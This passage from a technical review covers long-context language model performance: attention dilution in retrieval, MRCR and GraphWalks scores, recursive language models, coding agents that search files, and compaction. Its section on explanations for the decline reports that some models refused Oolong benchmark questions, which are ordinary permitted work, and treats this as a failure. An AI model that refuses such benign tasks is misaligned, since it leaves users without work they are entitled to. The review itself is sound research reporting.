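| BlockSearch | 95.8 | 18.8 | 0.2 | 97.0 | 13.0 | 0.5 |
| BlockSearch, shortlist of 256 | 96.0 | 38.2 | 18.8 | 98.2 | 86.5 | 78.5 |
| MSA | 93.8 | 27.5 | 16.0 | 97.0 | 84.0 | 75.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 95.0 | – | 16.2 | – | – | – |

Gollapudi and colleagues take Gemini's fall from 95.0% to 16.2% as a sign that the collapse is not specific to their model. The dense retriever's results make this doubtful. Its accuracy fell almost as far, from 95.5% to 20.2%, and input length can't be the cause because it reads only one document at a time. The test itself becomes harder as the collection grows. The smallest version has the 400 right documents and 100 others, an average of one similar document for every four questions, while the largest has 24 for every question. Most of Gemini's decline could therefore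 come from the additional similar documents.

Length has a much clearer effect on BlockSearch. With 10,000 documents from HotpotQA, BlockSearch found 0.5% of the right ones, while the dense retriever still found 79.5%. The cause was diluted attention. In the layer that determines the first digit of the code, the right document's share of the attention output fell from 91% with 500 documents to 1% with 10,000. The output's total size fell by only about a third, so later layers received a signal of similar strength that came almost entirely from the wrong documents.

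Some attention heads still identified the right document when the model as a whole did not. With 5,000 documents from MS MARCO, at least one head in one layer ranked the right document first for 33% of questions, though the model gave the right code for only 18.8%. With 10,000 documents, this figure fell to 8%.

Two changes to attention reversed most of the collapse. One multiplies the attention scores by *s* log *N*, where *N* is the number of documents and *s* is a learned factor. If the right document scores Δ higher than each of the others, its share of the attention becomes roughly

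1 / (1 + *N*^(1 − *s*Δ)).

If *s*Δ is 1, the right document gets half of the attention, however many documents there are. If *s*Δ is 0.5, it gets only 1% when there are 10,000 documents. The change raised accuracy on MS MARCO with 10,000 documents from 0.2% to about 17%. The right document still received only 2% of the attention in that layer, because its lead over the others also shrank as the collection grew.

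With the second change, a middle layer picks the 256 most promising documents, and later layers process only those. The model then nearly matched the dense retriever on both datasets, as the table shows. Sparse attention uses a similar kind of selection.

Matching a search engine is a modest result for a method whose million-token KV cache takes roughly a thousand times as much memory as the dense retriever's index. The modified model beat the dense retriever on LIMIT, a test built from short biographies that dense retrievers handle badly because it depends on exact wording. With 46 biographies to choose from, the modified model picked a correct one for 50.1% of questions. With 10,000 biographies, about 1.7 million tokens, it did so for 13.5%, compared with 2.9% for the dense retriever.

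The MSA row shows that the system picked the right document for 16% of questions when choosing among 10,000 documents selected to resemble one another. In its earlier results, MSA found nearly all of RULER's planted items at a million tokens, and its answers to MS MARCO questions got only slightly worse up to 100 million tokens. The measures differ, since in the test with similar documents, another document may also contain a good answer but counts as an error. Even so, a high score among unrelated texts clearly doesn't carry over to a collection of similar ones.

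### Explanations for the decline

Diluted attention is the explanation with the best experimental support, because researchers have intervened on it. Accuracy recovered when Gollapudi and colleagues sharpened attention or restricted it to a shortlist, and Hu and colleagues saw the same. Both groups tested small models on inputs far longer than those in training. Nobody outside the companies that make GPT and Claude can repeat these interventions on those models, so the importance of dilution in them is an inference from the arithmetic of attention.

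Chroma tested distractors directly on commercial models, and accuracy fell when it added sentences that resembled the answer. The dense retriever's results show how much harm similar documents can do even when each one is read separately. Distractors can't be the whole explanation, because Du and colleagues found losses with blank spaces too. The two causes also reinforce each other, since a similar document scores closer to the right one and takes more attention from it than an unrelated document does.

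The evidence on training is more indirect. Citing earlier work, Du and colleagues attribute the effect of distance to a bias that models acquire from seeing some positions much more than others in training. This bias would explain why accuracy fell even when the filler was hidden. It also fits with how Qwen's MRCR scores drop sharply beyond 256,000 tokens, the length of its longest training texts, and how MSA outperforms BlockSearch on large collections. But MSA is also a bigger model with a different design. Training the same model with different numbers of long texts would be a cleaner test.

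None of these three explanations shows why some models refused *Oolong* questions or used up their whole output limit on reasoning. Those failures depend on how developers train a model to divide its effort, so a better attention mechanism would not necessarily fix them.

### Scores of current models

The decline in retrieval accuracy seen in 2025 has almost disappeared in at least one leading model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announces a model released in September 2026 and reports results on the version of MRCR with eight near-identical requests. The model scored 100.0% on inputs of 256,000 to 512,000 tokens and 96.3% on inputs of 512,000 to a million. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 91.5% and 73.8% on the same ranges.

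Each figure is the model's best score at any level of reasoning effort, so users who choose a lower effort may see lower scores. OpenAI gives no MRCR scores for its competitors. It has since released GPT-6.2 Astra. The open-weight models from DeepSeek and Qwen scored lower on MRCR at a million tokens, though their developers used different test settings.

An MRCR conversation contains eight similar requests, however long it is. GraphWalks, another test from OpenAI, is more demanding. Its input lists the links of a network whose nodes have random names. In the easier version, the model names all nodes that link directly to a given node. In the harder version, it starts from one node and follows links outward step by step.

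According to Agentpedia, a website that summarized Anthropic's own results, Claude Mythos 5 scored 91.1 on the harder version at 256,000 tokens and 79.4 at a million. An earlier Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 85.9 and 68.1 at the same lengths. On the easier version, Mythos 5 scored 97.5 at a million tokens. These are F1 scores, which combine the share of returned nodes that are correct with the share of correct nodes that the model returned. As Chroma points out, a longer input in this test also means a larger network, so the drop on the harder version may be due to a more difficult problem as well as a longer text.

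It is less clear whether aggregation has improved as much. The newest flagship models in Bertsch and colleagues' results are Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2, both from late 2025, and both scored far lower on long lists than GPT-6 Astra now does on MRCR. Refusals and limited reasoning budgets accounted for many of the points lost on *Oolong*, so a model without those problems would probably do much better. How much better is unknown and can't be inferred from MRCR scores.

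### From synthetic tests to natural documents

Synthetic tests can change the length of the input and nothing else, and their correct answers are known with certainty. To do this, they use inputs that differ from most real documents. The entries in *Oolong*'s lists are independent, so a model never needs one entry to understand another, whereas in a contract, a definition on page 3 can change the meaning of a clause on page 90.

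Model rankings can differ between *Oolong*'s synthetic lists and its transcripts. DeepSeek-R1 did worse than random guessing on the lists but scored 47.9 on single transcripts, close to Claude Sonnet 4's 50.6. Gemini 2.5 Pro fell to 25.1 on lists of 128,000 tokens but scored 47.1 on transcripts of 175,000 tokens, the second-best result. A model has to judge nearly every line of a list, whereas it can save its reasoning budget on a transcript by skipping the large share of talk that is irrelevant to the question.

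It is unclear whether synthetic tests overstate or understate how well models handle natural documents. Chroma's results with shuffled essays suggest that coherent text is harder to search than disconnected sentences, which would make many synthetic scores too optimistic. Real documents also contain similar passages on the same subject, as the MS MARCO collection does. But they often repeat important facts and have headings, dates and summaries, all of which a list of random nouns lacks.

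Natural text is also difficult for systems that read only selected parts. Bertsch and colleagues gave GPT-5 a keyword search over the individual remarks in a transcript and a tool for running code, and let it take up to five steps. This system scored 16 points lower than GPT-5 reading the whole text with one transcript, and 18 points lower with two. Because the players keep returning to the same events, a search that returns single remarks can miss some events or count one twice.

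## Recursive language models compared with single-pass reading

A keyword search returns only matching passages, so it misses events described in other words. A recursive language model (RLM) can process the whole input by writing a loop that sends each part to a model in a separate call. Zhang and colleagues compared RLMs with single-pass reading, keyword search and compaction on inputs of up to 11 million tokens.

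### The program around the model

To its user, an RLM looks like an ordinary model that takes in text and returns text. Inside, a program works as follows:

1. It starts a Python session and stores the whole prompt there as a variable. It also adds a function that sends a piece of text to a model and returns the reply.
2. It calls the main model, known as the root. The root sees only the prompt's length, a short excerpt from its beginning and instructions for reaching the rest.
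3. The root writes code, and the program runs it. The program then adds the code to the root's history, along with the length and beginning of anything the code printed.
4. The program calls the root again with the longer history. This repeats until the root has stored a final answer in a variable, and the program returns the contents of that variable.

The root model's context grows slowly because the program truncates printed output. If each turn adds 2,000 tokens, GPT-5's 272,000-token window has room for 136 turns, and a single turn can start thousands of model calls.

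Many agents can also run code and call other models, but Zhang and colleagues point to three differences that limit them. If the agent puts the prompt in the model's context window, the input can't be longer than the window. If the model writes the final answer token by token, the answer can't exceed the model's output limit. And if the model has to write out every subcall, it can make only a few. For example, an RLM can label 10,000 customer messages in groups of 100 with a loop of a few lines, while a model that had to write out the 100 requests would also have to copy the messages into them, writing about a million tokens.

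The root model receives the same general instructions for every task. They encourage it to look through the whole input, explain that a subcall can read about 500,000 characters, and suggest strategies such as sending ten documents to each subcall. Qwen3-Coder-480B, a large open-weight model, needed an extra warning against making too many subcalls, because without it the model made thousands for basic tasks.

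### A question about pairs, step by step

OOLONG-Pairs uses lists of general-knowledge questions from *Oolong*, each with a date and a user number. Each question belongs to one of six categories, such as "location" or "abbreviation", but the list doesn't show which. In one task, the system must list all pairs of users who have each asked at least one question in the category "abbreviation" or "description and abstract concept". The input has 787 questions, including "What does IOC stand for ?"

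With Qwen3-Coder as the root, the RLM went through these steps:

1. It printed the first 500 characters, split the text into lines and looked at ten of them to learn the format.
2. It divided the lines into batches of 100 and sent each batch to a model with a description of the six categories. These eight calls took 77 seconds.
3. Ordinary code read the replies and recorded which categories each user had asked about.
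4. The code selected the users with at least one question in the two categories and found 131.
5. A double loop formed every pair of these users, 131 × 130 / 2 = 8,515 in all, and stored the list in a variable.

The run still produced a wrong answer. Qwen3-Coder failed to return the variable, so it checked its work and repeated the classification five times with new subcalls. When the program finally prompted it for an answer, the model wrote one itself instead of using the stored list. The run cost $1.12.

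The example also shows that the task requires less reading than its quadratic class suggests. All 20 questions in OOLONG-Pairs set conditions that a program can check for each user separately, even when the two users in a pair must meet different conditions. A model therefore has to label each entry only once and never has to read two entries side by side.

Labelling errors affect pairs more than single users. Suppose the code wrongly leaves out 6 of the 131 users and wrongly includes 6 others. About 95% of the selected users are correct, but only 91% of the pairs are (7,750 of 8,515).

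### Results with GPT-5

The comparison used four sets of questions:

- CodeQA has 50 multiple-choice questions about software projects of 23,000 to 4.2 million tokens. Each answer depends on a fixed number of files.
- BrowseComp-Plus has 150 research questions, each with 1,000 documents that total 6 to 11 million tokens. The answer requires facts from several of these documents.
- The *Oolong* questions, 50 in all, concern lists of 131,000 tokens, and nearly every entry matters.
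- OOLONG-Pairs has 20 questions on lists of 32,000 tokens, with F1 scores for the returned pairs.

In the RLM, GPT-5 was the root model and the cheaper GPT-5-mini answered the subcalls. The other systems included a code agent, which could run code but had the input in its context window. On BrowseComp-Plus, where the input doesn't fit in the window, one version of this agent had a keyword search instead. The compaction system read until its window was full, summarized what it had read and continued. To save money, it used GPT-5-nano, an even smaller model, to write the summaries. The table shows each system's score and average cost per question.

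| Method | CodeQA | BrowseComp-Plus | *Oolong* | OOLONG-Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single pass | 24.0 ($0.13) | 0.0 | 44.0 ($0.14) | 0.1 ($0.16) |
| Code agent, with search on BrowseComp-Plus | 22.0 ($0.06) | 51.0 ($0.71) | 38.0 ($0.61) | 24.7 ($0.75) |
| Code agent with subcalls | 24.0 ($0.06) | 0.0 | 40.0 ($0.85) | 28.4 ($1.11) |
| Compaction | 58.0 ($1.31) | 70.5 ($0.57) | 46.0 ($0.13) | 0.1 ($0.13) |
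| RLM without subcalls | 58.0 ($0.18) | 88.0 ($0.44) | 36.0 ($0.37) | 43.9 ($0.69) |
| RLM | 62.0 ($0.11) | 91.3 ($0.99) | 56.5 ($0.43) | 58.0 ($0.33) |

The RLM has the highest score on all four tasks, but GPT-5 could read every input in full on only two of them. It scored zero in a single pass on BrowseComp-Plus because every input exceeded its window. Some CodeQA inputs were also too long, so GPT-5's score of 24.0, about what guessing among four options would give, doesn't show how well it understood the projects that did fit.

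The *Oolong* and OOLONG-Pairs inputs fit easily in the context window. On *Oolong*, the RLM scored 12.5 points higher than a single pass at about three times the cost. With 50 questions, each score has a margin of error of roughly 14 points, so the size of the lead is uncertain. On OOLONG-Pairs, the single pass scored 0.1 and the RLM scored 58.0, a difference too large to be chance even with 20 questions. The difference may partly come from the length of the answer. At ten tokens a pair, listing 8,515 pairs takes about 85,000 tokens. A single-pass model has to write all of them without losing its place, while an RLM can produce them with a loop.

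Because these lists fit in the window, the compaction system probably had nothing to compact. Its scores and costs on *Oolong* and OOLONG-Pairs are close to those of a single pass, so they are weak evidence about compaction. The BrowseComp-Plus result is more informative because the system had to summarize repeatedly. Using GPT-5-nano for the summaries may have hurt its score, although Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-5 did about equally well in that role on 20 sample questions.

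On BrowseComp-Plus, the RLM can keep its costs low by leaving most of the text unread. One question was about a festival named after a vegetable stew, and the answer was the winner of its beauty pageant in a particular year. The documents came to 8.3 million tokens. GPT-5 wrote code that searched them for words from the question, such as "festival", and for guesses, such as "La Union", a Philippine province. One search led to an article, and a subcall on that article found the winner's name. Two more subcalls confirmed it, and the run cost $0.079 in total. Reading all the documents once at GPT-5-mini's price would have cost about $2.

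### Offloading and subcalls

An RLM combines context offloading with subcalls that a program can make in a loop. OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, lacks the RLM's kind of recursion but can work with offloaded input. When Zhang and colleagues stored the input outside its context window, it scored 94.0 on BrowseComp-Plus, slightly above the RLM, but only 4.8 on OOLONG-Pairs. Offloading alone therefore seems to be enough for inputs of millions of tokens when the answer depends on a few documents.

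Comparing the full RLM with the RLM without subcalls is a more direct test, because the two differ only in that feature. *Recursive Language Models Meet Uncertainty* (Alizadeh, Shojaee and colleagues, 2026) repeated this comparison on three of the tasks with the same models. The table shows how many points the score changed when the RLM could make subcalls.

| Task | GPT-5, Zhang and colleagues | GPT-5, Alizadeh and colleagues | Qwen3-Coder, Zhang and colleagues | Qwen3-Coder, Alizadeh and colleagues |
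|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeQA | +4.0 | −5.7 | −10.0 | +6.0 |
| BrowseComp-Plus | +3.3 | −3.7 | −1.3 | +0.8 |
| *Oolong* | +20.5 | +2.5 | +4.5 | +6.6 |
| OOLONG-Pairs | +14.1 | – | +5.8 | – |

Subcalls helped in every comparison on *Oolong* and OOLONG-Pairs, where the answer depends on nearly every entry. On the other two tasks, they helped in some experiments and hurt in others. This fits the idea that subcalls matter mainly when much of the input is relevant to the answer. The size of the benefit is much less certain, since the gain on *Oolong* with GPT-5 was 20.5 points in the original experiment but 2.5 in the repeat.

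Alizadeh and colleagues conclude that recursion is not the main reason RLMs do well. Their tests support this for search but did not include OOLONG-Pairs. Even on that task, GPT-5 scored 43.9 without subcalls, so subcalls account for only 14 of the RLM's 58 points. Without subcalls, the root model has to label questions by reading printed excerpts or by applying keyword rules, such as that a question beginning "How many" asks for a number. These rules are often right, and code can then form the pairs from the labels.

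Missing subcalls cannot fully explain OpenCode's score of 4.8, because the RLM scored 43.9 without them. Another possible cause is how the two systems return their answers. The RLM can return a long list from a variable, whereas a coding agent normally writes its reply token by token.

Alizadeh and colleagues also tested all six categories of LongBench-v2, the benchmark that contains CodeQA. Recursion helped more with code and structured data than with long documents and dialogue histories. A software project is already divided into files that a program can search by name and content, whereas splitting a conversation can separate a remark from its context.

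### Deeper recursion

In the main experiments, each subcall is an ordinary model call. In an RLM of depth two, a subcall can itself be a full RLM, which starts its own Python session and makes further calls. Depth three adds another level. At the deepest level, a request for a full RLM becomes an ordinary call. The root can choose either kind of subcall, but the instructions recommend a full RLM, which uses more compute, only for parts that themselves need several steps.

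With GPT-5, a recursion depth of three raised the score on OOLONG-Pairs from 58 to 76. The lists have only 32,000 tokens, so the extra levels weren't needed to fit the text into the context window. Any benefit must come from working on the parts more carefully. With only 20 questions, the size of the gain is uncertain.

Qwen3-Coder's BrowseComp-Plus score rose from 44.7 to 68.7 with deeper recursion, but several of its other scores fell. Zhang and colleagues attribute the decline to syntax errors. At each additional level, the model must write working code and return a result in the right form, so a run has more chances to fail.

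Errors of this kind were common even with one level. In the runs that Zhang and colleagues collected from Qwen3-Coder to train a smaller model, Qwen3-Coder misused the command for giving a final answer in 16% of turns and made mistakes when trying to return a variable in another 13%. Models also sometimes returned their plan as the answer. Qwen3-8B, a small model, often lacked the coding ability to work as a root. Qwen3-235B, a reasoning model, ran out of output tokens in several runs, but its score on *Oolong* still rose from 30% to 38%.

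### Costs and running times

An RLM's cost is hard to predict because the root determines how much work each run involves. On *Oolong*, runs with GPT-5 cost $0.43 on average, with a standard deviation of $0.85. Since cost can't fall below zero, a standard deviation that large means a few runs cost far more than the rest. Across the three tasks other than BrowseComp-Plus, the median RLM run cost less than the median single pass, but the most expensive RLM runs cost much more than any single pass. A developer who sets a price based on the typical run would lose money on the most expensive ones.

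Models also differ in how many subcalls they make. Qwen3-Coder averaged about 500 in its successful *Oolong* runs, far more than GPT-5. For one question, it had to say whether one category was more common than another in a list of 3,182 entries. It made hundreds of subcalls, costing $0.38, but its final program counted only about the first 1,000 entries. Its answer was still correct. A sample is often enough to tell which of two categories is more common, but not to count them exactly. A correct answer from an RLM therefore doesn't prove that the system read the whole input.

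The running times had a long tail too, mainly because the program made subcalls one after another. A hundred five-second subcalls take more than eight minutes in sequence but could take a few seconds in parallel. In *Recursive Language Models: the paradigm of 2026*, Prime Intellect (2026) tested a version that can make subcalls in parallel, but this version was still much slower than a single model in every test. GPT-5-mini did not always use the parallel function, and the subcalls generated many additional tokens.

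### Short inputs

With short inputs, an RLM has the extra work of programming without the benefit of avoiding a long context. Zhang and colleagues tested GPT-5 on inputs of about 8,000 to 262,000 tokens. The RLM did consistently better than a single pass only above 16,000 tokens, and did slightly worse at smaller sizes. In tests by Alizadeh and colleagues, RLMs often did worse than single-pass reading below 131,000 tokens.

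Wang (2026), in *Think, But Don't Overthink*, reproduced part of the original study with two other open-weight models, DeepSeek v3.2 and Kimi K2. Wang tested them on *Oolong* and on finding a single planted fact.

| Task and model | Single pass | RLM, depth 1 | RLM, depth 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted fact, DeepSeek v3.2 | 100.0 | 85.0 | 70.0 |
| Planted fact, Kimi K2 | 100.0 | 90.0 | 90.0 |
| *Oolong*, DeepSeek v3.2 | 0.0 | 42.1 | 33.7 |
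| *Oolong*, Kimi K2 | 86.6 | 60.0 | 55.0 |

Using an RLM made both DeepSeek and Kimi K2 much slower and worse at finding a planted fact. DeepSeek took an average of 3.6 seconds in a single pass, 89.3 seconds with an RLM and 344.5 seconds with a recursion depth of two. Kimi K2's score on *Oolong* fell by more than 26 points with an RLM, although GPT-5's had risen.

These results come from one run with 20 questions per condition, so DeepSeek's drop from 100 to 85 on the planted fact is a difference of three questions. Wang found that DeepSeek scored zero on *Oolong* because it gave long explanations instead of the short answers the scoring program required, although it had worked out the answers. Its rise from 0 to 42.1 is therefore no evidence that the RLM helped it read.

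The *Oolong* inputs were probably also short. Wang allowed lengths of 1,024 to 65,536 tokens and took the first 20 questions in the dataset. According to Prime Intellect, the dataset lists its questions in order of input length, which is why Prime Intellect drew its own at random. If so, all 20 of Wang's questions may have had inputs of only about 1,000 tokens, since there are 50 questions at each length. In one of the published failures, the model counts just four questions in one category and three in another, which is consistent with a short input. Kimi's result would then agree with the original study, in which a single pass also did better on short inputs.

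Wang's logs show failures that did not involve a text too long to read. Kimi K2 sometimes returned a line of Python that would print the answer, without the answer itself. DeepSeek spent more than 12 minutes on one counting question, rechecking results it already had. When asked to find a planted "magic number", DeepSeek instead listed the magic numbers of nuclear physics, which it knew from training. The wording may have contributed to that error, because the question was about the numbers "for unknown", apparently a blank that the test program had failed to fill.

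Prime Intellect, which builds and promotes RLMs, found a similar mix of gains and losses with GPT-5-mini on 50 questions per test. Its RLM did worse than a single pass on mathematics and on *Oolong*'s synthetic lists. It did even worse on the lists when the instructions recommended heavy use of subcalls. On lists with printed labels, the RLM wrote a program to count the labels and got every answer right.

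The RLM was much better than a single pass on *Oolong*'s game transcripts, including those of 300,000 to 400,000 tokens. Some of this lead arose because the service rejected the single-pass model's longest inputs, and rejected inputs earned no points. Still, Bertsch and colleagues had found that GPT-5 with a keyword search did worse on transcripts than GPT-5 reading them whole. Subcalls that read long stretches of a transcript may avoid some errors caused by retrieving single remarks.

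### Taking control away from the root

Many failures come from the code that the root model writes, so one remedy is to have it write less. *The Y-Combinator for LLMs* (Roy, Ji and colleagues, 2026) replaces that code with a small library of tested operations that split a text, apply a model to every piece, and filter, combine or pair the results. A planner chooses the operations before the run begins, and the model only answers questions about pieces that fit comfortably in its context window.

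The planner can then calculate the amount of work in advance. If it splits a text of *n* tokens into *k* parts, and splits those again until each piece has at most τ tokens, the number of levels is

*d* = ⌈log*ₖ*(*n* / τ)⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up. A text of 128,000 tokens with *k* = 4 and τ = 8,000 needs two levels and 16 pieces. An ordinary RLM has no such limit, because the root decides when to stop.

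Roy and colleagues compared the two designs on nine models and four kinds of task, with inputs of up to 128,000 tokens. Fixed operations did better in 29 of 36 comparisons and cut running time by a factor of 3.3 to 4.1. On OOLONG-Pairs, the gain reached 28.6 points. Weak models gained the most on average, which fits the finding that poor coding holds them back. However, a fixed plan can't change course after an unexpected discovery the way GPT-5 did when its search led to an article about the festival.

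*LCM* (Ehrlich and Blackman, 2026) also moves the loops from the model into the surrounding program. Its coding agent, Volt, scored higher on *Oolong* than Anthropic's Claude Code at every length from 32,000 to a million tokens, with both using Claude Opus 4.6. Ehrlich and Blackman's company makes Volt, so an independent test would be more convincing.

Alizadeh and colleagues let the root write its own code but run the root eight times and keep the most common answer. They also consider the model's stated confidence and the length of its reasoning. With GPT-5, this raised the RLM's *Oolong* score from 53.0 to 65.5. Eight runs without subcalls scored 60.7, higher than a single run with subcalls. By their definition, confidence and length only decide among runs that gave the same answer, so they can change the result only when answers tie or differ in wording. Even so, they report that the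 full method did better than any one signal alone. Running in parallel keeps the delay short, but eight runs use roughly eight times as many tokens.

*Recursive Agent Harnesses* (Lumer, Paul and colleagues, 2026) replaces each subcall to a plain model with a complete agent that can read files, search and run code. Lumer and colleagues tested this system on 199 *Oolong* questions with inputs of 1,000 to 4 million tokens, using GPT-5 throughout, and compared it with scores that Cao and colleagues had published for the same set. Single-pass reading had scored 59.2, an RLM 64.4 and the coding agent Codex 71.8. The new system scored 81.4. The RLM led single-pass reading by only about five points, even though the longest inputs exceed GPT-5's window. Lumer and colleagues did not measure the cost of the additional agents.

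### Comparisons beyond GPT-5's window

Zhang and colleagues also tested 20 BrowseComp-Plus questions with increasing numbers of documents. At about 8,300 tokens per document, around 30 fit in GPT-5's context window. GPT-5's accuracy declined as the number of documents grew, even when a keyword search selected documents beforehand. With 1,000 documents, the RLM answered all 20 questions correctly, and the version without subcalls answered 18. A perfect score on 20 questions is consistent with a true accuracy as low as 86%.

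The RLM, compaction, keyword search and OpenCode could all process the input of 1,000 documents, so the comparison between them is fair in that respect. It shows that a system can answer such questions without a window of 10 million tokens, but not whether it answers them better than a model with such a window would. Kubicek and colleagues have extended the context window of Qwen3.8-27B to 10 million tokens, but they tested the model on other questions and did not compare it with an RLM.

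The choice of documents may also have made the search easier than usual. Zhang and colleagues included the documents that contained the evidence and drew the rest at random from a larger collection, so most of the rest were probably on unrelated subjects. The tests with 10,000 similar documents showed that finding the right text is much harder when many others resemble it.

The direct evidence on dense tasks comes from lists that GPT-5 could read in full. The RLM did better on these, by a large margin on tasks involving pairs. Newer models are better at finding facts in long inputs, and some accept a million tokens. If they have also become better at counting and listing, RLMs may now start to help only at lengths well above 16,000 tokens. Kimi K2's score of 86.6 doesn't settle this, because its inputs were probably too short to test it.

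The cost comparison depends on how often users return to the same documents. Zhang and colleagues estimate that reading the 6 to 11 million tokens for one BrowseComp-Plus question with GPT-5-mini would cost $1.50 to $2.75, if its context window were large enough. The RLM cost $0.99 per question on average. But each question in the test came with its own selection of documents. A company that asks hundreds of questions about one fixed collection could process it once with a single-pass model and keep the KV cache, which would avoid paying the full reading cost each time.

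## Agents that work in short contexts

Retrieval, file-reading agents and compaction can all keep a model's context short without recursion.

### One search or the whole text

When windows were short, a single search worked surprisingly well. Xu, Ping and colleagues (2023) found in *Retrieval meets Long Context Large Language Models* that a model with a 4,000-token window and simple retrieval did about as well on long texts as one with a window stretched to 16,000 tokens, and needed much less computation.

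By July 2024, stronger models had reversed this result. *Retrieval Augmented Generation or Long-Context LLMs?* (2024) compared the two methods on nine sets of questions. The retrieval system cut each text into passages of 300 words and gave the model the five that best matched the question. Gemini 1.5 Pro averaged 37.3 with these passages and 49.7 with the full text, and GPT-4o averaged 32.6 and 48.7. The averages were close for GPT-3.5-Turbo, and retrieval did better on the two sets with the longest texts. Those texts averaged 147,000 words, far more than the model's 16,000-token window could hold.

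Two months later, *In Defense of RAG in the Era of Long-Context Language Models* (2024) argued that retrieval could still beat giving the model the full text if the passages stayed in their original order. With 128 retrieved passages, restoring the order raised Llama 3.1 70B's score on one set of questions from 38.4 to 44.4. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because the later system retrieved about 16,000 tokens and the July one only about 2,000. The July study also found that retrieval nearly matched the full text once it used more than 50 passages.

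Retrieving more text helps only up to a point. In *Long Context RAG Performance of Large Language Models* (2024), most of 20 models first gained and then lost accuracy as the amount of retrieved text grew. *Long-Context LLMs Meet RAG* (2024) found this rise and fall with strong search tools but not with weak ones. A strong tool probably finds the right passage early, so later passages mainly add distractors. Whether retrieval helped also depended on the model. On *LongBench v2* (2024), Qwen2.5 scored 4.1 points higher with 32,000 tokens of retrieved text than with its whole 128,000-token window, while GPT-4o did slightly better without retrieval.

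These models are now old, but one weakness of a single search doesn't depend on the model. Suppose a user asks for the nationality of a song's performer. Searching for the question's words may find a page about the song, which names the performer. The page that gives the nationality may not mention the song, so finding it takes a second search, for the performer's name. On MuSiQue, a set of such linked questions, GPT-4o scored 16.1 with retrieval and 41.7 with the full text. On questions about single scientific papers, retrieval did slightly better (46.0 against 44.5).

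*Retrieval Augmented Generation or Long-Context LLMs?* lists three other causes of failure: questions too general to search for, questions too long and complicated for the search tool, and questions whose answer the text only implies. An example of the last kind is a question about what caused the shadow behind a spaceship, where the passage that reveals the cause never mentions a shadow.

The same study also tested a compromise. The model first received the five passages, and it received the full text only if it replied that they didn't contain the answer. GPT-4o matched its full-text score with 61% of the tokens. Gemini used 38% of the tokens and scored about three points lower than with the full text.

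### Coding agents that search and process files

Cao and colleagues removed the fixed search step. They saved each document as a text file in a folder, or a single long text as one file. They then gave Codex, running GPT-5, only the question and the location of the text. Codex could search for keywords, print chosen lines and write its own programs. The instructions did not suggest how to search.

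For one question, Codex had to identify an American professional gamer whose game came from a company with a founder married to a parenting expert, without being told the name of the game or the company. It first searched 100,000 files for "parenting and public" and found nothing. It then searched for Riot Games and the names of its founders, which it had apparently learned in training. It found the name of a founder's wife in one file and confirmation of her doctorate in another, and a search for players of the company's game led to the answer. The run took more than 15 searches.

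The table gives scores on 200 questions per benchmark, except in the row of published results. The search agent is GPT-5 with a retrieval tool that it can call repeatedly.

| Method | BrowseComp-Plus (750 million tokens) | *Oolong*, synthetic (536,000) | *Oolong*, transcripts (385,000) | LongBench v2 (188,000) | Natural Questions (3 trillion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, "full context" | 20.0 | 59.2 | 22.5 | 61.0 | 27.0 |
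| One search | 65.0 | 45.5 | 13.4 | 50.5 | 47.0 |
| Search agent | 72.5 | 31.4 | 19.1 | 59.0 | 49.0 |
| RLM | – | 64.4 | 23.1 | 54.0 | 55.3 |
| Best published | 80.0 | 64.4 | 24.1 | 63.3 | 50.9 |
| Codex | 88.5 | 71.8 | 33.7 | 61.5 | 56.0 |

The top row is an imperfect test of a single pass. The scores on BrowseComp-Plus and Natural Questions come from the random samples mentioned earlier. On the other benchmarks, GPT-5 read inputs longer than 200,000 tokens in overlapping windows and combined its answers. The size given for the largest collection, three trillion tokens for Natural Questions, seems far too high, because Natural Questions draws on Wikipedia, whose English edition has roughly five billion words.

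Cao and colleagues report an average gain of 17.3% over the best published results. This is the mean of five relative changes: about +11%, +11%, +56%, −1% and +10%, in the order of the table. For each benchmark, they used the best of up to four agent set-ups. Claude Code with a keyword-ranking tool produced the 56% gain, scoring 37.5 on the transcripts. Codex with no added search tool gained about 14% on average, or 5.8 points. On three benchmarks, the published scores come from the full set of questions rather than the sample of 200. On Natural Questions, the RLM was the strongest rival, ahead of the published system and less than a point behind Codex.

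On the synthetic lists, Codex cost $0.19 per question, compared with $1.42 for reading everything. On BrowseComp-Plus it cost $0.70, about six times as much as a single search.

Codex worked differently depending on the task. On the synthetic lists it hardly read anything. For one question, it had to find which user had the most sentence pairs that contradict each other, out of 1,772 pairs. Codex wrote about 300 lines of Python that searched for words such as "not" and "never" and for mismatched numbers. It tried to install a small language model to judge the pairs, but failed and used its rules instead. Such rules are crude, which may be why Lumer and colleagues later scored higher on the same questions with a system that could start an agent for each part of the list. On LongBench v2, where Codex wrote almost no code, it scored about the same as GPT-5 with the text in its context.

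On BrowseComp-Plus, Codex answered 89 of 100 questions when the documents were in separate files and 83 when they were all in one large file. With separate files, it also printed chosen lines about seven times as often and ran fewer searches. Cao and colleagues attribute this to training on code, which is organized in folders, but the six-question difference could be due to chance.

The other experiment added a search tool. With a standard keyword-ranking tool, accuracy on the 200 questions fell from 88.5% to 78.5%. Codex relied on the tool and ran a third fewer searches of its own. A tool that searches by meaning lowered accuracy to 84.0% on the 200 questions but raised it by a point on the set of 100, so its effect is unclear.

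### Compaction at a threshold and after every action

An agent's own history also fills the context. Belcak and colleagues compared three ways of handling it on tasks with many steps. The baseline keeps the full history. The second method is compaction at a threshold, which works as follows with a limit of 16,000 tokens:

1. The agent works normally until the conversation reaches 12,000 tokens.
2. The program tells the model to stop and write a recap. This lists the goal, established facts with exact file paths and values, changes made, checks run, failed approaches and remaining steps.
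3. The program discards the conversation and starts a new one that contains the instructions, the task and the recap. Files the agent has changed stay as they are.

The third method repeats this after every action. The context never contains more than the task, the model's latest recap and the result of one command.

Belcak and colleagues found that ordinary summaries made poor recaps because they were meant to cover the whole history and overemphasized whatever came up repeatedly. The best recaps contained selected facts needed for the work ahead and kept the task nearly word for word.

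The table shows the percentage of tasks solved on three of the six benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified has 500 real bugs from public software projects, and a fix counts only if it passes the project's tests. Terminal-Bench has 89 command-line tasks. FRAMES has 824 questions that each require facts from two to fifteen Wikipedia articles.

| Benchmark and model | Full history | 48,000 limit | 24,000 limit | 16,000 limit | One action per context |
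|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench, Claude Opus 4.5 | 70.0 | 73.6 | 74.8 | 68.8 | 70.2 |
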